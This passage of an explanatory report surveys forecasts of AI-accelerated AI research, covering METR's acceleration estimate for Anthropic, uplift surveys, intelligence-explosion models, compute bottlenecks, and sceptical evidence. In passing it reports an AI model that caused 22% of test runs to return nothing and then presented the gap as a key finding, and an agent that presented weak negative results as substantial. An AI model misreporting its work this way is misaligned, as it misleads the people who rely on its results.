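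The result is sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives labour slightly more weight, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which lowers the uplift needed for a doubling from 6.3–9 to 5.3–7.4 before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. If experiments matter more than Cotra assumes, the required uplift rises. The result would change much more if the acceleration itself were smaller, as the table's last row illustrates.

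### Anthropic's code output

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared code base as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, estimated what this implies about the researchers' total output.

Code is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on it and that AI does nothing for the other half, and uses the same kind of formula as Cotra:

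labour uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated uplift depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding. To merge 8 times as much code in 17% of their time, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, and the time saved would produce an uplift of 2.75. If extra code is a very good substitute, they might spend 95% of their time coding and need to write code only 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of 3.1. An uplift below 2 would be hard to explain unless the code had changed.

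AI may well have made code longer. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as they did without it. Kwa takes a middle figure of 1.83, allows for AI helping least with the most important code, and gets an uplift of only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code of little value, such as a web page to display the results of one experiment. If AI code were 1.5 times as long as it needed to be, and half of what remained after trimming it were worthless, useful output would be about 2.7 times what it was before and the uplift would be 1.6.

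Wordy code is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa estimates a speedup of about 2.5 times from coding tools alone, though colleagues at METR disagree. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate of the speedup would rise from 2.8 to 3.2 times.

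Kwa's figure is far below Cotra's 10, partly because Kwa's is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, after better models had arrived. But METR's 1.9 covers the whole year from October 2025, with the spring in the middle. A typical uplift of about 2.5 over that year fits an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.3 better than one of 1.7. Either uplift grew very quickly over the summer, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses.

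### Self-reports and METR's developer trials

Staff give higher figures. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median respondent reported producing 4 times as much with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely. In its April description of Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the acceleration well short of a doubling and said that it was mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement.

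Self-reported speedups may not measure what forecasters care about. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from only 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value because AI helps most with tasks that people would not otherwise have bothered to do. The same respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027.

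METR has reason to be wary of such answers. In a trial from February to June 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks done by experienced developers of open-source software. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) restated the result. METR (2026) cited this research when it criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It also criticised the survey's small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

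This is a good reason to doubt self-reports, but it is weak evidence that AI still slows people down, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker and some developers had little practice with them. The developers misjudged the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing Anthropic's informal figure of 12 by that factor still gives 8. However, people may misjudge a large speed-up by much more than a small one.

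In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why this produced little useful evidence. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and AI probably helped those developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results showed some speed-up, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

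### Other explanations for the acceleration

Progress at Anthropic could have sped up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. The simplest would be more computing power, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Kwa has compute tripling every year, and steady growth raises both the old rate of progress and the new one, so it would not explain a speed-up. METR's statement covers only training compute, though. If compute for experiments grew faster than before, software would improve faster without help from AI, and Cotra's arithmetic would overstate the labour uplift.

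The apparent acceleration may also reflect a single jump from a larger model. Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, and the first Mythos model scored unusually well. Mowshowitz grants that the data for public models fit a jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are included, because they raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay found that a jump combined with a moderately faster trend, 1.63 times the old one, also fits METR's graph well. That would still be an acceleration, but extending the 1.9 estimate into 2027 would assume another Mythos-sized jump.

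In a comment on the assessment in his running LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may also have had a speed-up that OpenAI went through earlier. The pace of ECI progress doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that acceleration on three of four measures. But nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was mostly in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

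This explanation fits the lower figure METR gets with all developers included, and METR thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits the 80% less well, which is METR's guess about the acceleration now and rests on evidence nostalgebraist could not see. Both could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the speed-up and AI research assistants have kept it going. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) also attributes part of the acceleration to reinforcement learning making progress easier. Davidson adds that people who attribute less of the acceleration to AI must think a given amount of research now produces more progress than it used to, so a sceptic about AI's contribution should still expect somewhat faster progress.

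Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Companies can train models on problems that resemble the tests, which raises scores more than ability at other work. If Anthropic used to do this less than its competitors and then started doing it more, the AECI would show an acceleration that customers and researchers would barely notice. Many of the tests are also becoming too easy for Anthropic's models, as METR's own tasks are. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for reasons like these, and says the link to broader ability is uncertain.

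Scores from the next year should help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning late, its trend would become steeper and then stay straight, as OpenAI's did. A larger model would produce a single jump. If AI research assistants are the main cause, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the trend should keep getting steeper unless harder ideas or scarce compute hold it back. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

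## Models that turn faster research into a date

If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecaster can't simply extend last year's rate of progress. Better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. But each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

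Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on software because the feedback loop would run fastest there. A company can put an improved AI to work on its own research almost immediately, whereas a better chip takes years to design, manufacture and install. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

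### The simplest version of the loop

Suppose that AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Let S be the level of the software, defined so that doubling S doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model needs two equations, in which k is a constant:

S = E^r

effort added each month = k × S

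The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so if r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last. The AI now supplies effort twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.59 / 2 = 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long. The general formula is:

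time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress keeps accelerating when r is above 1 and keeps slowing when r is below 1, although the software still improves. The four months for the first doubling in the table is an illustrative assumption.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 months |
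| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 years |

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

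Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty in these estimates of r substantial, citing limited data and simplified assumptions. The data also come from a period when people did the research and had more chips to work with every year, so it is hard to infer from them what would happen if research labour multiplied but chips did not. The value of r could also change over time. If it started at 1.5 and dropped below 1 once researchers had used up the better ideas, the acceleration would stop.

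The simple model also can't give a date for AGI, because it starts after AI has already replaced the researchers. A forecast has to cover the earlier years, when people and AI share the work.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, built an earlier model of that period called the Full Takeoff Model. It estimated how much training compute AGI would need by comparison with the human brain. It then divided AI research and chip development into many tasks and let AI take over more of them as effective compute grew. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that with newer data the median of Davidson's model falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's own model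 uses measured AI capabilities instead of the comparison with the brain.

The first stage of the project's model ends when AI automates coding. In the original version, the modellers extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need. They then adjusted the trend, which moved the date later because growth in chips and staff will probably slow, and earlier because AI will help with research. They also thought each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

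That last assumption can move the forecast by years. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029. Switching to a plain exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, moved it to 2034, but also using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

In the second stage, AI improves at what the project calls research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but the company eventually runs out of compute for them. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The length of the stage depends on how good an AC's taste already is, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding has sped up the research.

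In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The modellers ask whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up come faster than the last. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The simple model gives that ratio when r is about 0.8, well below Ho and Whitfill's range, though a different quantity doubles in that model. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Growth in compute can keep progress going in the other 62%, so the results range from superintelligence within months of a SAR to a loop that fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

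Only some of the inputs, METR's time horizons and past growth in compute and staff, are measured. The time horizon that AC requires is a guess, and so is much of what happens once AI approaches it. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the project used the speed at which AI had passed through the human range on other measures, but AI may not improve at choosing experiments at the same speed. The project also has to assume how much better the best researchers are than ordinary ones. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo both assumed that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one.

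The modellers run the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a spread of dates, then adjust the result by judgement. In December, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. He had reason to expect mistakes because the project's previous model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027 on its median settings, and the new one put it in December 2031.

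That five-year change came more from correcting the model than from learning anything new about AI. About two of the years came from giving less weight to the help AI provides before it can fully automate coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the speed-up from intermediate systems. The modellers attributed roughly another year each to slower growth in compute and staff, limited compute for experiments, and revised settings, mostly for time horizons.

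### From December 2025 to August 2026

The dates then moved in the other direction. The table gives each author's median for AC after adjustments by judgement.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August, 10th to 90th percentile | January 2027 to April 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

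In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their median estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks AC requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his forecast for AC about six months earlier.

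By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons, since nobody knows which one corresponds to AC. Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median settings were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at AC:

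doublings needed = log₂ ((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2

At five months each, these take about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The target matters less here than it does with time horizons. Raising it to the full model's uplift of 32 would add less than four months. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound for the current uplift, 1.04, would add almost two years.

The doubling time is harder to know. Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview had arrived ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would arrive in November 2027.

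They based a third method on revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The authors extended this relationship, allowing for slower growth, to a guess at what a company with AC would earn. Kokotajlo's settings gave similar AC dates for all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards the views they already held.

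The August version also made very fast progress after AC less likely, because it now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later and surprised the modellers. They took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues now wrote that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. This was a larger change for Lifland than for Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's August median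 for AC, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

They used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
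| Extend the growth in software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods do not allow for AI speeding up research any further, so their dates could be too late. Allowing for uncertainty in the settings of the taste extrapolation moves its date by two months. For uplift per ECI point, the later date assumes that staff reported their uplift accurately, and the earlier one assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's toy model puts superintelligence about a year away, and SAR before that, but only if software improvements alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, which in the simple model means that r is above 1.

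Other researchers also noticed that a compounding acceleration would soon lead to superintelligence. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility but worried that people were treating it as the baseline. He also asked why anyone had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace.

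The filtered model gives the earliest date but is the least convincing method. It uses the August settings and keeps only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September. Also requiring a 1.2-fold acceleration in May made the predicted dates later, because uplift had grown more slowly in the simulations that met both conditions.

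Discarding simulations that don't fit a surprising result makes sense if the model is basically right. But if the model considered that result very unlikely, the model may be wrong, and its most extreme simulations are then a poor guide to what comes next. The authors looked for mistakes in both the model's settings and its structure. One of the main possible mistakes they identified was how the model treats coding by AI that falls just short of an AC. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

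The December model moved the dates later partly by reducing the effect of AI that can't yet automate all coding. If METR is right, that reduction may have been too large. But a large speed-up today could mean either that AC is close or that AI can help a great deal while AC is still some way off. SAR would arrive sooner in the first case.

### Relying on one redacted report

The authors call METR's report their biggest single source of evidence. The 1.7 in the filter is one value from a wide range. If AI is responsible for 80% of the excess over 1, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration puts AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6. At the bottom of that range, the August forecasts would need much less revision. dprkay's reading of the graph, which includes a one-off jump for Mythos, would put AI's contribution at about 1.5.

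Two of the November methods depend less on METR's graph. Self-reported uplift gives mid-2028 and Anthropic's automation levels give late 2027, so removing the report would not move the median back to the 2030s. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But these numbers also come from Anthropic, and what counts as "supervision" is partly a matter of judgement. The most important missing evidence is similar data from a second company.

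Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses a survey at OpenAI to estimate how much AI speeds up research. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind after working out what a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher would mean. By his arithmetic, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI, and he doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli converts those answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times per researcher, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster.

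The survey is a better check than asking people how many times faster they feel, because respondents have to think about what they would give up. It still doesn't measure the whole effect of AI, since the 1.3 includes only the gain since GPT-5.2, which was already useful. OpenAI may also get less help from its models than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. The choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 7.

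### Compute for experiments

The feedback loop supplies more research labour but no more chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra labour can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is close to 0, more of one input is nearly useless without more of the other, as with cars and drivers.

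The table uses a standard formula that gives labour and compute equal weight and keeps compute fixed. When σ is 1, it becomes the square-root formula that Cotra used to estimate labour uplift.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

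With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output, so no number of AI researchers would keep the loop going. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In its main model, labour and compute were strong substitutes. But σ fell to about 0 when the paper allowed for experiments that need more compute as the largest models grow. The same data can support an intelligence explosion or rule one out, depending on whether researchers need to run their tests at close to full scale.

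Chan and colleagues think that question is open. A trick that works in a small model may do nothing in a large one. But researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. The AI Futures Project also replies that better judgment about which experiments to run gets more out of a fixed supply of compute. If AI chooses experiments that are four times as valuable, that is roughly like having four times the compute. A company with a huge amount of AI labour could also move to research that needs fewer experiments. Both seem likely to help, but nobody has measured how much either could help.

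Faster growth in experiment compute could also explain some of the acceleration at Anthropic, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute very likely did grow faster than before, because a company should give its researchers more compute as they become more productive. He calculates that doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help.

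That is about a quarter of the acceleration in METR's main estimate, so it would weaken the November forecast but not refute it. Tadepalli expects compute to explain about as much as AI labour does, which would require a larger increase than the one in his example. The distinction also matters for future progress, because a company that moves chips from other uses to experiments eventually runs out of chips to move, whereas each better AI researcher can help build the next one.

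### Harder ideas and tasks that AI can't do

The simple model already includes diminishing returns, which lower r. METR saw no strong sign of them at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. That is mildly reassuring for a short forecast, but a year of data is weak evidence about what happens after AI has made ten years' worth of progress. Adding researchers also has diminishing returns, because people or AIs working in parallel often try the same things.

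Tasks that AI can't do could matter even more. If AI does 90% of a project's steps ten times as fast, and a person does the other 10% at the old speed, the whole project goes only 5.3 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this to 9.2, and the limit is 10 however fast the AI gets. If the AI instead stayed at ten times the old speed but took over nine-tenths of the person's steps, the project would also go 9.2 times as fast, and the limit would rise to 100.

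*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways that better technology can speed up the feedback loop. Efficiency gains let each chip do more AI research, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. More efficient AI therefore helps less and less while people still have to do some of the work, and a forecast based on efficiency alone could show an explosion that the remaining human tasks would hold back.

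Automation can overcome this problem if the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. Davidson and three economists showed that fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

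Some of the delay would be the same whether people or AIs did the research. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a better training method does not help the company's research until a model has been trained with it. A company can shorten the wait by improving an existing model, or by making training efficient enough that a new model needs less of it. In August, Halstead allowed for unknown delays of this kind by giving a 25% chance that the step from AC to TED-AI takes at least six months, however short the forecasting model's estimate.

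### From AI research to everything else

A SAR only has to be good at AI research, and the models have the least evidence about the step from there to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project says that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, and in December Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model's estimate of the speed of progress after AC less than its date for AC. METR's report doesn't help with this step, and Tadepalli argues that it gives someone who expected AI to stall between SAR and TED-AI no reason to change their mind.

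Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence in every field. In AI research, an agent can quickly test whether a change helped. In biology, the equivalent test may take months in a laboratory, and in many other jobs people don't agree on what a good result is.

Kokotajlo responds to doubts about current methods by arguing that faster research would also find better ones. He considers it plausible that today's AI falls well short of people at learning on the job and from few examples, but he doesn't think AI has to fix either weakness before it can dramatically speed up AI research. He expects new methods to follow soon after that. This is a good answer if the obstacle is a missing algorithm, but a weaker one if AI needs the results of experiments that nobody has run, since a thousand-fold increase in AI researchers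 would not make cells grow faster.

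## Reasons to expect a longer wait

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both accept that AI is improving fast. Someone who expects a longer wait has to argue either that AI lacks some ability that current progress won't supply, or that progress will slow.

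### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could replace its own staff by giving six models 11 tasks from its work, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, had its own workspace and Google account, and got one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the work by hand against the requirements it sets for employees. The score is the percentage of those requirements that the work met, and Epoch could safely hand over a task only if the work scored 100%.

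Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%. Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong reported that none of them did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are close on Epoch's benchmark index.

The models may have met the easier requirements first, so these scores don't mean that AI is two-thirds or four-fifths of the way to doing the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking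 out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness for unsupervised work.

The best reply is that the scores could rise quickly. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points within weeks, although OpenAI's gained nothing. Epoch has already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. The models also get only one attempt and no feedback, which is a harder test than most employees face.

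But doing every task on a list would not automate the job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho forecast when AI would do three of his own tasks well enough for him to use the results. His dates for a 50% chance of success were late 2027 for rebuilding an interactive website, mid-2028 for publishing an article online, and late 2028 or early 2029 for writing one. He still expected to keep his job for several years after that. If AI writes better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such tasks only after automating the others, so forecasts based on known tasks will tend to be too early.

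AI scores much lower on other tests of paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelance websites, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025. The figure was still below 5% by mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. The autumn's models came out after that result. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a November benchmark of valuable work such as chip design and law, on which the best model scored 12%. Its makers wanted the test to be hard for the best models, so 12% is not the share of such work that AI can do.

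The length of the wait also depends on how AGI is defined. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, where AGI means AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. That definition leaves out most whole jobs, because they also involve dealing with other people.

### Deciding what is worth finding out

The shortest forecasts depend most on AI's ability to do research, and its weaknesses in research are now fairly well documented. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to run the model, additional credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would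 a conference submission.

The agent did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised its drafts dozens of times and raised many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study.

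Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all the same failures on one of the questions, so the choice of model probably didn't cause them, but both models now have stronger successors. An October experiment in which an agent chose its own questions points to a similar weakness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated the agent's papers at or near workshop standard, but low on novelty and generality.

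The strongest evidence against this objection comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who separate research taste from coding. The AI they are testing only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second AI writes the code and runs it. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They compare the AI with human experts working under the same conditions, using the better or best human attempt at each of eight tasks:

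compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needs for a given score / chip-hours the AI needs for that score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

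The speed-up disappears if one measures the quality of the final result instead of the chip-hours needed to match a human. By that measure, performance relative to the expert has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models are reaching a good answer much sooner, but the best answer they eventually find is improving no faster than before. Forecasts that treat taste as a multiplier on compute should use the chip-hours trend, but those that depend on AI finding things people would never have found should probably use the quality trend.

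TasteVal also supplies the research problem and a score that shows whether an experiment helped. The agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for itself what would count as a convincing answer, and it did worst at this. The two results are compatible, since AI may already be better than experts at experiments that improve a given metric but still be poor at choosing which metric to use.

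Training can improve this kind of judgement, at least where records exist. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) collects 502 points in past AI projects where one direction turned out better than another. A model that learned from explanations of the better choices also chose better on unfamiliar tasks, and its advice helped agents finish more of them. The method seems harder to apply to questions that take years to answer, because there would be few completed examples to learn from.

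### Learning on the job

People get better at a job as they do it. An AI model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the model can carry a lesson forward only by writing it down and rereading it later. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. Epoch found little evidence that the models learned from experience.

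A developer could keep training the model on its daily work, but that tends to damage what it already knows. 张's Chinese article *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?") covers a panel where three AI developers discussed this problem. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, said that a model starts to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates by ordinary methods. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

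Some researchers think they know how to fix catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, which gives them a reason to be optimistic, but they don't defend present methods. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

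Companies might also manage without models that learn on the job by replacing their models more often. O'Neill described a coding model whose developer tests a new version every five hours and releases it if it has improved. The panel expected new models to come out weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, when the difference between retraining and learning on the job would matter much less. Frequent retraining would suit skills that millions of customers need, but it would be less useful for learning how one law firm's partners like their contracts drafted, because there is little data and training a shared model on it could expose the firm's secrets.

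The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a prominent supporter of this objection, has changed his mind about what it implies. He had argued for a year and a half that models' poor learning limits their usefulness, as he recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months, and that superintelligence would follow by 2030.

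His two views are consistent if AI research requires less learning on the job than most work. Much of what an AI researcher needs to know is in code, papers and experiment logs, which a model can read. In other jobs, the important knowledge is often in colleagues' heads. Models' poor learning on the job may therefore delay SAR only slightly but lengthen the gap between SAR and TED-AI, unless the SAR solves the learning problem.

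### LeCun, Chollet and Marcus

Some critics think that the whole approach is wrong, so that more of it will never produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, used to support this with a simple calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then:

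probability that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong and any error ruined the answer, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. Later results made this argument outdated. Models now write many thousands of tokens while working on a problem and go back to correct mistakes, so few errors are irretrievable.

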